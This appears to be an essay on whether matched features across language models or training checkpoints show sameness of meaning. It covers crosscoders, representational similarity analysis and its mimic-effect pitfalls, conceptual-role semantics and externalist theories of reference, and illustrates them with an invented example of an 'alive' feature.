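# What matching features across models can show about meaning and reference

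## Matched features, functional role and reference

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work on the inside, especially the large language models behind chatbots. Much of this research looks for pieces of a network's internal activity that go with a recognisable property of the text, such as a plural noun or a request that the model will refuse. Researchers now often look for matching pieces in two networks, or in one network at two stages of its training. When a piece of activity in the first closely matches a piece in the second, they tend to conclude that both networks have the same concept. That conclusion rests partly on measurement and partly on an assumption about meaning, a subject philosophers have long debated.

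### Activations, features and latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, a token's state is a long list of numbers called its activation. A list of four thousand numbers is a point in a space of four thousand dimensions, and a direction in that space is a particular mixture of the numbers. Most current methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. According to this hypothesis, a network encodes a concept as a direction, and how far an activation extends along that direction gives the strength of the concept on that input. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that fails in some settings. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property that they take a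 network's internal activity to encode, and they usually identify a feature with such a direction.

Single neurons make poor features, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks encode more features than they have dimensions, so that features have to share neurons. To pull them apart, researchers train a second, much simpler network on the activations of the first. This tool, the sparse autoencoder or SAE, rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few learned directions:

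h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each term belongs to one latent, a learned unit of the autoencoder. The number fᵢ is the latent's activation on the input; it is never negative and is zero on most inputs. The vector dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, which is the same for every input. Training reduces both the squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty on the size of the f's. The penalty keeps the number of active latents small.

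A latent is a product of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and it may or may not capture a feature of the network. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish latents from features because one feature can be spread over several latents or absorbed into a more specific one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) grades claims about features on six levels. The lowest is that the activations carry some statistical trace of the feature. Higher levels include the claims that a method has recovered the feature's actual direction and that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the expected pathway. The highest is that an account of the feature predicts results it was not fitted to. None of the levels concerns what makes a feature stand for one property rather than another that usually accompanies it.

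### How a crosscoder pairs two checkpoints

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained separately produce two dictionaries whose entries aren't matched to each other. Researchers can pair the entries afterwards, or they can build in the pairing from the start by using a crosscoder, an SAE trained on several models or checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in its training) at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

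Take an earlier checkpoint A and a later checkpoint B. The same text goes through both and produces an activation a in the first and b in the second. The crosscoder computes one number per latent from the two together, with a learned reading vector for each checkpoint and a constant:

fᵢ = max(0, uᵢᴬ·a + uᵢᴮ·b + cᵢ)

It then reconstructs both activations from the same numbers, using a separate decoder direction for each checkpoint. With constant terms left out, the reconstruction â is the sum of all fᵢdᵢᴬ, and b̂ is the sum of all fᵢdᵢᴮ. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over a large body of text:

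L = ‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors at A and at B. The third is a penalty that multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder directions, and the constant λ sets the weight of that penalty against accuracy. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that adding the two lengths separately encourages latents that belong to only one model. If a latent helps to reconstruct B but not A, any length in its A direction adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks that direction towards zero.

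A crosscoder latent has a single activation on each input, computed from both checkpoints jointly. Lindsey and colleagues accordingly describe the method as counting a feature as the same wherever it is active on the same data, even if its direction has changed. To find out whether A and B respond differently to an input, one has to measure each checkpoint separately, for example by measuring how far a extends along dᵢᴬ and how far b extends along dᵢᴮ.

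### From a match to "the same concept"

Researchers match features across two models by pairing those that have similar directions, have similar activations or share a crosscoder latent. Suvorikova and colleagues define the first two kinds of similarity precisely for latents from separate SAEs. Direction similarity is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Activation similarity is the average product of the two latents' activations, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They add a causal measure, which compares how the model's output changes when a researcher removes each latent's contribution.

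Researchers usually go from a match to a claim about concepts as follows. A researcher finds a latent with a decoder direction in both checkpoints and computes its relative decoder norm, ‖dᵢᴮ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖). A value near 0 means that the latent belongs to A, a value near 1 that it belongs to B, and a value around 0.5 that they share it. The researcher then computes the cosine between dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ, collects the top-activating examples (the inputs on which the latent is most strongly active), and uses them to label the latent. If the same label fits both checkpoints, the researcher records the latent as one concept that both have.

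Lindsey and colleagues reasoned this way about Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Each version had between four and five thousand latents that the other lacked. Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two versions, which the researchers took as a sign that each of these features represents the same concept and does the same job in both. For a few thousand, the cosine similarity was very low or negative. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using these old concepts in new ways, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues similarly read low cosines as "same features, used differently". Both groups present their work as preliminary. This reasoning treats a high cosine as evidence that the concept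 is the same, but treats a low cosine only as evidence that the concept is used differently.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied the same reading to training history in *Crosscoding Through Time*. They trained crosscoders on sets of checkpoints from three small open models and took shared features to indicate "concepts that persist". They labelled each latent they studied using the training sequences that activated it most, and measured its causal effect on grammatical tasks. Cosine similarity may not make sense between models with different architectures, because their activation spaces have different coordinates and often different sizes. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) therefore tested the match by translating a steering vector (a direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations) from one model to the other through the shared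 latents. It took the successful transfer as strong evidence of a "meaningfully aligned representation space".

Any of these checks can go wrong. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports many latents that were classed as shared even though their two directions had a cosine near zero. Top examples also cover only a small fraction of the inputs that activate a latent. But even if the tools work properly and every check comes out well, that alone doesn't show that the matched features have the same meaning.

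### What a representation is and what it stands for

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that researchers sometimes use "feature" for an item inside the model, such as a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle of a representation and call what it stands for the content. The vehicle is the pattern of activity that has causes and effects within the network. Cosines, decoder norms and co-activation are all comparisons of vehicles. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this point against the popular idea that large models are converging on one representation of reality. In their view, alignment measures may show that two systems organise information in similar ways, but they don't provide a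 criterion for what either system represents.

A feature's functional role lies between its vehicle and its content. It consists of what causes the feature to be active and what its activity causes inside the network and in its behaviour. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that an internal state can carry highly relevant information in an easily readable form and yet have no effect on anything downstream. They also show that a correlation alone settles little about what a state represents. For example, certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, but such a cell could be representing an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a bit of surface texture.

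The correlation leaves open what the features refer to. The reference of a representation is the thing, kind or property in the world that it stands for, and its extension is the set of all actual cases to which it correctly applies. A feature for dogs may activate on a horse seen in bad light, but the horse is still not part of its extension. Two different properties can also have the same extension. In a world without intensive care, for example, "has a beating heart" and "is capable of consciousness" might apply to exactly the same people.

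### An invented example: "this person is alive"

Intensive care can separate heartbeat from brain function, which ordinarily go together. *Familial Cognitive Dissonance in the Context of Brain Death* defines brain death as the irreversible end of all functions of the whole brain, including consciousness and spontaneous breathing. A ventilator can keep oxygen flowing to such a patient, whose heart goes on beating. The law treats the condition as equivalent to death by heart and lung criteria, and *Death pluralism* counts at least 83 countries with protocols for diagnosing it. The reverse happens in heart surgery, when a heart-lung machine takes over circulation and breathing and surgeons often stop the heart while the patient remains alive.

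A hypothetical example, with invented numbers, involves two checkpoints of one language model. In all the text that checkpoint A has processed, heartbeat, breathing and consciousness occur together or not at all (a sleeper counts as conscious, since the capacity is intact). One feature is active when a passage describes a living person, and researchers label it "this person is alive". By checkpoint B, the training text has included brain-dead patients on ventilators and operations on heart-lung bypass. In B's world model, which is the network's internal representation of what exists and how those things are related, the three signs can now occur separately, and death is tied to the loss of brain function.

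A crosscoder assigns the feature one shared latent, with a relative decoder norm of 0.51 and a cosine of 0.97. The top-activating examples at both checkpoints are of healthy, active people. The table gives separate readings for five passages, including cases that were absent from A's training data but that a researcher can still give it as input.

| Passage describes | Heartbeat | Breathing | Capacity for consciousness | Reading at A | Reading at B |
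|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A runner finishing a race | yes | yes | yes | 9.6 | 9.7 |
| A teacher in front of a class | yes | yes | yes | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| A patient on heart-lung bypass | stopped | replaced by the machine | yes | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| A brain-dead patient on a ventilator | yes | by ventilator | no | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| A body in a mortuary | no | no | no | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The readings in the two hospital rows have roughly swapped places, and both are far below the top of the list. How to interpret the swap depends on what the feature stood for at A. If it stood for being alive, then 6.8 for the brain-dead patient was a mistake, and the reading at B corrects it. If it stood for something like a beating heart and a moving chest, then 6.8 was right, and B's reading of 0.9 reflects a different property. Even the meaning of "alive" is not completely fixed. *Foundations for consensus on establishing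 a unified definition of death* notes that many jurisdictions still keep two legal standards of death, one neurological and one circulatory.

### Three kinds of change

Response change means that a feature becomes active on different inputs, as in the hospital rows. This might happen without any change in the feature's effects or in what it stands for. For example, if later training adds Portuguese text, the feature may become active on Portuguese reports about people in good health.

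A feature's role changes when its activity comes to have different effects or different links to other features. The "alive" feature might respond to exactly the same passages at B as at A, and still refer to the same property, but now raise the probability of words about discharge dates because the later training text included hospital records. Bayazit and colleagues describe a similar case in the small language model Pythia, where they give a latent a single label, a detector of the string "man", across three checkpoints. The first checkpoint accounted for 52 per cent of the latent's total measured effect on grammatical agreement, the second for 1 per cent and the third for 46 per cent.

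Reference change means that a feature comes to stand for something different in the world. This is the hardest of the three to picture in isolation, because it need not change anything inside the network. If reference depends partly on how a surrounding community uses the word "alive", a legislature that redefines death could change what the feature stands for without changing any of its readings or effects. Some theories of meaning allow this and others rule it out. A reference change that leaves both the match and the top-activating examples unchanged is called hidden semantic drift, whether or not readings on less prominent inputs change.

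The "alive" feature has a shared latent, closely aligned directions and the same healthy people at the top of its list at both checkpoints, but the network's account of life and death has changed between them. Either the feature refers to the same property at both checkpoints, and B has better information about that property than A, or it refers to a different property at each. To establish what the match shows about meaning, we need to know which facts would decide between these descriptions, whether any of those facts lie inside the network, and what experiment could reveal them.

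## The case that sameness of role is sameness of meaning

According to conceptual-role semantics, a representation's meaning depends entirely on facts inside the network, namely which other representations lead to it and which follow from it. On this view, the "alive" feature means *alive* because descriptions of walking and talking activate it, and because its activity makes words about plans and meals more likely and words about funerals less likely. Someone who had described all of these links would have nothing more to learn about the feature's meaning.

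The view is easiest to accept for a word like "and", which doesn't stand for any object in the world. Someone understands "and" if they infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and infer each of those from the combined sentence. Role also explains how two expressions can apply to the same cases but differ in meaning. Even in the world without intensive care, "has a beating heart" leads to thoughts about pulses and "is capable of consciousness" leads to thoughts about pain. Role also explains how people can share concepts even though no two brains are wired the same way, because the same pattern of relations can occur in very different materials.

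If a feature's meaning is just its place in a pattern of relations, matching features across models is a way of comparing meanings. When two networks contain the same pattern, features in corresponding places would have the same meaning. The pattern needs to be rich, because three or four features can often be matched in several ways that fit equally well. A second good fit is much less likely when there are thousands of features with uneven relations among them.

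Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have applied the idea to language models. According to a summary of their position in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), large language models capture important aspects of meaning, provided that meaning comes from relations between internal states and not from architecture or training. A model that has only processed text could then have a concept of being alive without ever having sensed a living thing. We would have to examine how the model's internal states relate to one another to find out whether it has that concept.

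### Concepts as positions in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland gave the role view a geometrical form, which he calls state-space semantics. It uses a layer's activation space, which has one axis for each neuron. In *Neurosemantics*, Churchland (2007) describes concepts as functionally salient points, regions or trajectories in such spaces. He contrasts this with the language-of-thought view, on which concepts are wordlike elements of a language-like internal system. In state-space semantics, nearby points have similar meanings. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) mention several findings in favour of state-space semantics, including that people largely agree about which things are similar and that they identify a word faster after seeing a related one.

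Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore raised a difficulty for Churchland's proposal in 1992. On that proposal, two people's concepts are similar if they have similar positions in the same space. But two people have the same space only if its axes mean the same for both of them, and whether two things mean the same was the original question. Laakso and Cottrell accept that meaning depends on relations within a space, but they argue that one can compare two spaces without first identifying their axes, by comparing the distances between points in each.

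Their method has four steps:

1. Present the same m stimuli to both networks and record the hidden-layer activation that each stimulus produces. (A hidden layer lies between a network's input and its output.)
2. Within each network separately, compute the straight-line distance between every pair of activations. This gives m(m − 1)/2 distances per network.
3. List the two sets of distances in the same order, pair by pair.
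4. Compute the correlation between the two lists. A result of 1 means that the distances in one network are an exact linear function of the distances in the other.

None of these steps directly compares an activation in one network with an activation in the other, so the networks can have different numbers of units. The example below uses four passages and two invented networks, X with two hidden units and Y with three.

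| Passage describes | Activation in X | Activation in Y |
|---|---|---|
| A runner finishing a race | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 8) |
| A teacher in front of a class | (4, 1) | (3, 6, 14) |
| A body in a mortuary | (1, 5) | (8, 4, 0) |
| A skeleton in a museum | (4, 5) | (11, 10, 6) |

The two columns look unrelated. The four passages form six pairs, with these distances:

| Pair | Distance in X | Distance in Y |
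|---|---|---|
| Runner and teacher | 3 | 9 |
| Runner and body | 4 | 12 |
| Runner and skeleton | 5 | 15 |
| Teacher and body | 5 | 15 |
| Teacher and skeleton | 4 | 12 |
| Body and skeleton | 3 | 9 |

The average distance is 4 in X and 12 in Y. Subtracting the averages leaves −1, 0, 1, 1, 0, −1 for X and −3, 0, 3, 3, 0, −3 for Y. The products of corresponding entries add up to 12. The squares add up to 4 for X and 36 for Y, and the square root of 4 × 36 is also 12, so the correlation is 12/12 = 1. Y's arrangement is X's, tilted into three dimensions and made three times as large. Shifting, rotating or flipping an arrangement leaves its distances the same, and a uniform change of scale does not change the correlation.

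Four stimuli are too few to support a claim about meaning, though. Suppose that in Y the runner swapped places with the body, and the teacher with the skeleton. All six distances would stay the same and the correlation would still be 1, because the geometry shows only that the two pairs are some distance apart, not which pair is alive. A larger set of passages, in which the living cases varied more than the dead ones, would remove the ambiguity. The role view therefore depends on a match rich enough to rule out such swaps.

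### The colour experiments

Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on small networks trained to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample came with spectrophotometer readings of light intensity at different wavelengths. They kept twelve readings per sample and encoded them either as decimals between 0 and 1, as binary digits, or as bell-shaped bumps of activity spread over several input units. A fourth encoding replaced the readings with a three-digit serial number for each sample. The encodings stood in for "species" with different sense organs.

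For each encoding they trained five networks with three hidden units, each from a different random start. The hidden layers of networks with the same encoding all correlated above 0.87. Those of networks trained on different encodings of the readings correlated above 0.8, and their correlations with the serial-number networks were somewhat lower. The figure of 0.8 is less impressive because the three encodings of the readings were already alike before any training. Decimals and bumps correlated almost perfectly as inputs, and binary digits correlated at about 0.6 with both. The serial numbers are a harder test because, as inputs, they were almost uncorrelated with the other encodings. They still carried some information about colour, since the researchers had numbered the samples colour by colour.

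A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using only decimals and a version of the serial numbers. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among networks with three or more, those that shared an encoding developed nearly the same geometry whatever their size, with an average correlation of 0.934 for both encodings. The hidden layers correlated with the input patterns at only 0.232 for decimals and 0.333 for serial numbers, so the networks hadn't simply copied their inputs. But the correlation between the decimal networks and the serial-number networks was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this is most likely because they trained these networks for less time.

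They conclude that their measure is a robust criterion of similar content. The result of 0.3 is consistent with that, since such a criterion can also show that contents differ. But both groups of networks had learned to sort the same samples under the same five labels, so if the measure tracks meaning, the two groups did this with rather different concepts of colour. And where the correlations were high, some of the agreement must have come from the labels, which the experimenters gave to every network.

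### Fodor and Lepore's objections

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, deny that any of this bears on meaning. In a semantic space, as they use the term, each axis is a property. In one of Churchland's examples, a space for faces, if one axis is nose width, a face's position on that axis is how wide the viewer takes the nose to be. Closeness in the space depends on the choice of axes. If the weight of the face's owner replaces nose width, closeness will no longer predict which faces people find alike.

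Different people also have different axes. Suppose you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I've never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has an axis that mine lacks. Fodor and Lepore ask how many such differences our concepts of Nebraska can have and still count as similar, and they find nothing in the geometry that answers the question. The geometry also doesn't settle how much weight each axis should have. The "alive" feature raises the same problem. Checkpoint B's world model separates heartbeat from brain function, whereas A's has a single axis for both. The similarity between the two concepts of life depends on how much weight the extra axis gets, and someone has to decide that before measuring anything.

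The axes also need meanings of their own. If a concept gets its content from its position on the axes, and an axis gets its content from the concepts positioned along it, the explanation is circular.

Fodor and Lepore argue that even identical geometries can have different contents. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* illustrates this with two people's representations of a dog. One person represents the dog as small in size and medium in speed, and the other as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has the same position in both spaces, but the two people represent dogs differently. If cats and horses also happened to fall in corresponding places, the distances in the two spaces would correlate perfectly.

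Churchland replied in 1998 that Laakso and Cottrell had answered the challenge decisively, since their measure works despite differences in wiring, sensory input and number of neurons. He argued that a theory of meaning could use similar content instead of identical content. In a passage that Shea quotes in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), Churchland says that the content of a point depends on both its position relative to other contentful points and its causal relations to stable features of the environment.

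Fodor and Lepore replied that Churchland had changed the subject. The axes of a neural space are neurons and those of a semantic space are properties, so a way of comparing neural spaces is not yet a way of comparing semantic ones. In their view, he had shown how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, which is an interesting question but has nothing in particular to do with meaning. They doubted that he had shown even that. If a pattern of activity in a small group of neurons causes an animal to flee, the same neurons in a larger brain may have no such function, because their function depends on what else they connect to. And if causal relations to red things give the redness axis its content, causal relations to dogs could presumably give the concept of a dog its content directly, so that its position in the space would explain nothing further.

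They also objected to relying on similar content. If two expressions mean the same, they apply to the same cases, but two expressions with merely similar meanings may not. In their example, lying comatose on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but if Nixon is lying comatose on his deathbed, it doesn't follow that he is dead. Even if two concepts of death scored 0.97 on a measure of similarity, one might apply to a patient and the other might not.

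Fodor and Lepore are right that a step is missing between similar activity and similar meaning. Shea supplies that step for a restricted class of networks. He argues that the items that carry content are clusters of points in the hidden layer, so adding a neuron needn't add a semantic axis. A cluster represents the property that its inputs share, that distinguishes them from the inputs in other clusters, and that bears on the network's task. If two networks are trained on the same samples to give the same outputs, and their hidden layers form clusters, a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test indicates that the clusters have the same contents. Shea calls a high score sufficient but not necessary for sameness of content, because two networks could have clusters with the same contents in different arrangements. His account supports the measure but somewhat weakens the role view, because the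 distances between points only pick out the clusters, and what a cluster represents depends on the samples.

Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, draws out a consequence of Fodor and Lepore's charge of holism. If the content of each representation depends on the content of all the others, as holism holds, one can compare whole spaces but not single representations. Researchers who match latents, however, compare them one at a time. A strict role theorist would have to treat the statement that latent 4,012 means the same in two checkpoints as shorthand for a claim about the two checkpoints as wholes.

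### Planted cues and representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists adopted the method as representational similarity analysis (RSA) without settling the argument. Kieval traces RSA directly to Laakso and Cottrell, and its founding 2008 paper names them as an inspiration. Researchers show the same stimuli to two systems and record the activity. For each system, they put the pairwise distances between activity patterns into a table, called the representational dissimilarity matrix, and correlate the two tables. This lets them compare a monkey with a person, or a brain region with an artificial network. The underlying idea, as Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) put it in *Representational geometry*, is that the geometry of the points "defines the nature of the representation", a claim Churchland could accept.

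The geometry depends partly on the analyst's choices. Kieval describes brain scans of people looking at pictures. The researchers had to choose how many voxels (small blocks of tissue) to include, and the division between faces and bodies became fainter as they included more. At 10,000 voxels it had almost disappeared.

Dujmović and colleagues identify a deeper problem, which they demonstrate in four studies. They begin with two mathematical functions that represent the same simple inputs in different ways. In one, the similarity of two inputs x and y depends on the straight-line distance between them:

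k₁(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

In the other it depends only on the angle between them:

k₂(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The two geometries correlated strongly on a set of birds and bicycles arranged so that inputs close in distance were also close in angle. The correlation was low on dogs and aeroplanes, where closeness in distance did not imply closeness in angle. Dujmović and colleagues call the false agreement on the first set a mimic effect, and the change in the score with the choice of stimuli a modulation effect.

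They then trained image-recognition networks on photographs in ten categories. One network learned from ordinary photographs. Another learned from photographs in which they had planted a single pixel, at a position that gave away the category. This network came to rely completely on the pixel, sorting the altered photographs perfectly but the originals at or barely above chance. The researchers had chosen the ten positions so that the distances between them followed the distances between categories in the normal network. When they tested the two networks on photographs that contained the pixels, the similarity score was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score fell sharply for networks trained with pixel positions that followed some other pattern, and it was low for every pixel-trained network when the test photographs had no pixels.

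The third study used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. The planted cue was a small patch. Networks that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as closely as networks trained normally. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* reports no significant difference between the two groups. When the researchers compared all 3,200 images individually instead of averaging over categories, the patch networks scored higher than the normally trained ones. Their scores dropped when the patches were placed elsewhere or left out.

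A critic could reply that Dujmović and colleagues built the coincidence in by copying the layout of the patches from the monkey data. In the fourth study, they instead placed single pixels using only the ordinary hierarchy of the categories, with animate things near one another and faces nearer to other faces than to bodies. Networks that relied on these pixels matched human brain activity as well as normally trained networks did, and random placement lowered the score. Colour, texture and shape tend to follow the same hierarchy in real photographs, which makes accidental mimicry quite likely. The study does not establish that any particular published match is accidental, and Dujmović and colleagues say that finding the responsible cue would be hard.

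The four passages about life and death can produce the same effect if the runner and the mortuary body stay but a brain-dead patient on a ventilator replaces the teacher and a patient on heart-lung bypass replaces the skeleton. If X groups cases by heartbeat, as checkpoint A did, the brain-dead patient takes the teacher's old position near the runner, and the bypass patient takes the skeleton's old position near the body. If Y groups them by brain function, as B did, the two patients swap positions. The runner–ventilator and body–bypass distances are then 3 in X and 15 in Y, the runner–body and ventilator–bypass distances are 4 and 12, and the runner–bypass and ventilator–body distances are 5 and 9. The correlation between the distances in X and Y was 1 and is now −1, although neither network has changed.

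### What a role theorist can answer

A role theorist can accept all of these results. The pixel networks failed on ordinary photographs, so their internal states had different causes from those of a normal network, and therefore a different functional role. The experimenters could tell this from the networks' performance alone. The similarity measure failed because it compares only the distances between states on one set of stimuli. Those distances are just one part of a representation's role, which also includes its causes and effects. Researchers can compare those effects more directly, for example by stitching the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. The studies are evidence against treating a similarity score as a measure of role, but they leave open whether role fixes meaning.

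One can also make the test for a match more demanding by adding stimuli that separate properties which usually occur together, as the hospital cases do. If the score stays high, the match covers more of the role than before. No finite set of stimuli can rule out every alternative, but the evidence for any empirical claim has the same limit.

The dog example looks weaker once the spaces are larger. Size affects which doors a dog fits through and speed affects whether it catches the rabbit, while usefulness and furriness have other consequences. Two people who placed dogs at the same position on two axes would soon draw different inferences if their axes stood for different properties. Fodor and Lepore can answer that the concepts of doors and rabbits also need their content explained. I think the best response is that the whole pattern fixes the contents together, as a set of simultaneous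 equations can fix several unknowns. But some sets of equations have more than one solution, and so can a pattern of concepts, as the example of swapping the runner and the mortuary body showed. The pattern in a large language model is much larger and more irregular, which makes a second solution less likely but does not rule it out.

Holism is a harder problem for the role theorist. Later training gave the "alive" feature new links to ventilators and brain scans. If every link contributes to meaning, the feature's meaning changed, and so did the meaning of everything connected with it. The role theorist can say that the old and new meanings are similar enough for most purposes, but that doesn't help much in deciding whether a brain-dead patient is dead.

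The alternative is to count only some links as part of the meaning and treat the rest as beliefs. Philosophers call this the analytic–synthetic distinction, and Fodor and Lepore think there is no such distinction. In the example, B has a new concept if the link between being alive and having a heartbeat was part of what the feature meant at A. If the link was only a belief, B has the same concept and has corrected a mistake. Comparing the links at both checkpoints would show which ones changed, but not which ones had been part of the meaning.

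Following Churchland's appeal to the environment, the role theorist can also extend role beyond the network to the things that cause its inputs. If role stops at the edge of the network, every change of reference involves some internal change, and hidden semantic drift is only drift that the researchers' measurements were too coarse to find. But if role includes outside causes, two networks could match in every internal respect and still refer to different things, as the two speakers do in Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment.

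## The case that reference depends on history and the outside world

Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" is a different compound, which he abbreviated as XYZ. XYZ fills the planet's rivers and looks, tastes and behaves like water. The story is set before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, so a speaker on Earth and a counterpart on Twin Earth believe the same things about what they call water and draw the same inferences from the word. Putnam concluded that they still refer to different things, the Earth speaker to H₂O and the counterpart to XYZ. His position, called semantic externalism, is that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

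In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) think scientists discovered that water was H₂O and did not give the word a new meaning. They therefore reject the objection that "water" used to cover any liquid with the right look and taste until chemists narrowed its meaning. If they are right, a traveller who reached Twin Earth in 1700 and called the liquid there "water" would have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect. A theory on which meaning is only internal role cannot account for that mistake.

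Putnam also gives an example from ordinary life. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech and have the same vague beliefs about both. Their word "elm" still refers to elms, because they defer to people who know the difference. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", the statement is false.

### Chains of use

Saul Kripke made a similar case for names. In Mandelkern and Linzen's version, a student called Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved that. If a name referred to whoever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and Luke would be right to say that Peano proved the theorem. But Luke's claim is false, because his "Peano" refers to Peano.

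Kripke explains that someone first gives a name to a person or thing, which he calls a baptism, and other people then pick it up from one another. A later speaker who uses the name refers to whatever was named at the start of this chain. Each new user has to intend to refer to the same thing as the previous one did, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain. Cappelen and Dever (2021) point out in *Making AI Intelligible* that, since the chain may have begun before the speaker was born, someone could know everything that had ever happened to the speaker and still not know what the name refers to.

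### Twin Earth for networks

Suppose the two planets have produced the same library of text, word for word. An engineer on each planet trains a language model on the local library, using the same architecture, the same random starting weights and the same order of passages. Training is arithmetic on text, so barring hardware faults, the two models end with identical weights.

The two models match perfectly on every comparison, so comparing them is in effect comparing one model with itself. Matched directions have a cosine of exactly 1, the distances between activations correlate perfectly, and removing a feature has the same effect in both. But according to the externalist, the "water" feature stands for H₂O in the Earth model and for XYZ in the other, even though nothing inside the models shows which is which.

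*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) describes a very similar case, in which a community speaks English*, which has the syntax of English but a wildly different interpretation. If text in the two languages had the same statistics, a model would plausibly learn exactly the same weights from either.

A twin case for the "alive" feature needs only two countries. People in both write the same things about the living and the dead, and none of their text mentions a ventilator. Doctors in one country count a person as dead once the brain has irreversibly stopped working, while doctors in the other count a person as alive as long as the heart beats. Everyone else defers to the doctors. Two otherwise identical models, each trained on one country's text, would both give a brain-dead patient a reading of 6.8, as checkpoint A did. If reference depends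 on the local doctors' criterion, that reading is mistaken in one model and correct in the other.

Real communities with different surroundings would not write identical text, so nobody will come across a pair of models like this. The example still shows that, if externalism is true, a perfect match between two models cannot guarantee that they refer to the same things, because the match covers only what is inside the networks. The difference in reference has no effect on what either model does, but it can affect whether their statements are true. For example, "There is water in this glass" might be true from one model and false from the other.

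### Whether a language model's words refer

So far the argument has assumed that a language model's words refer to something. To examine whether they do, Mandelkern and Linzen use a contrast taken from Putnam. Ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke texts the same words. Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. The difference is that Luke got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano, so he can refer to Peano even if he knows little about him.

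A common argument that models can't refer is that they receive only strings of symbols, and symbols alone don't determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the strings have a history, because people wrote them using words already connected to things, and that Luke had no better access to those connections than a model has. Whether a model can refer then depends on whether it belongs to the speech community, which they leave open. They doubt that inference is the obstacle, since language models are best at connections between words. Intention is a harder problem, because a speaker may need some implicit intention to use words as the community does, and it is unclear whether a model could have one. But they warn against setting a higher standard for models than for small children.

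They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen as the only link to the world. Izzy learns to use the screen well and eventually writes about Peano. They expect most people to accept that Izzy refers to Peano. The case makes it hard to insist that reference requires direct contact with the world, but it doesn't settle whether reference requires intention, since Izzy is human and presumably has intentions.

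Cappelen and Dever drop the requirement of an intention. They think Kripke described how humans happen to refer, and that a theory for machines should keep only the more abstract pattern. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that classifies loan applicants. Programmers label past borrowers as high or low risk, and training rewards the network for matching the labels. Cappelen and Dever propose that this process, though it involves no baptism, anchors the output to the property of being high risk.

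Cappelen and Dever admit that the details are unsettled. Suppose a programmer mistakenly labels three reliable borrowers as high risk. The anchor could be the property that the labelled cases actually share, which might be "high risk or one of those three people", or the property that the programmer had in mind, which is simply "high risk". To choose between such options, they ask which interpretation would give the system's users the most knowledge. The same network could then be about different things for users with different interests, which is awkward for anyone matching features.

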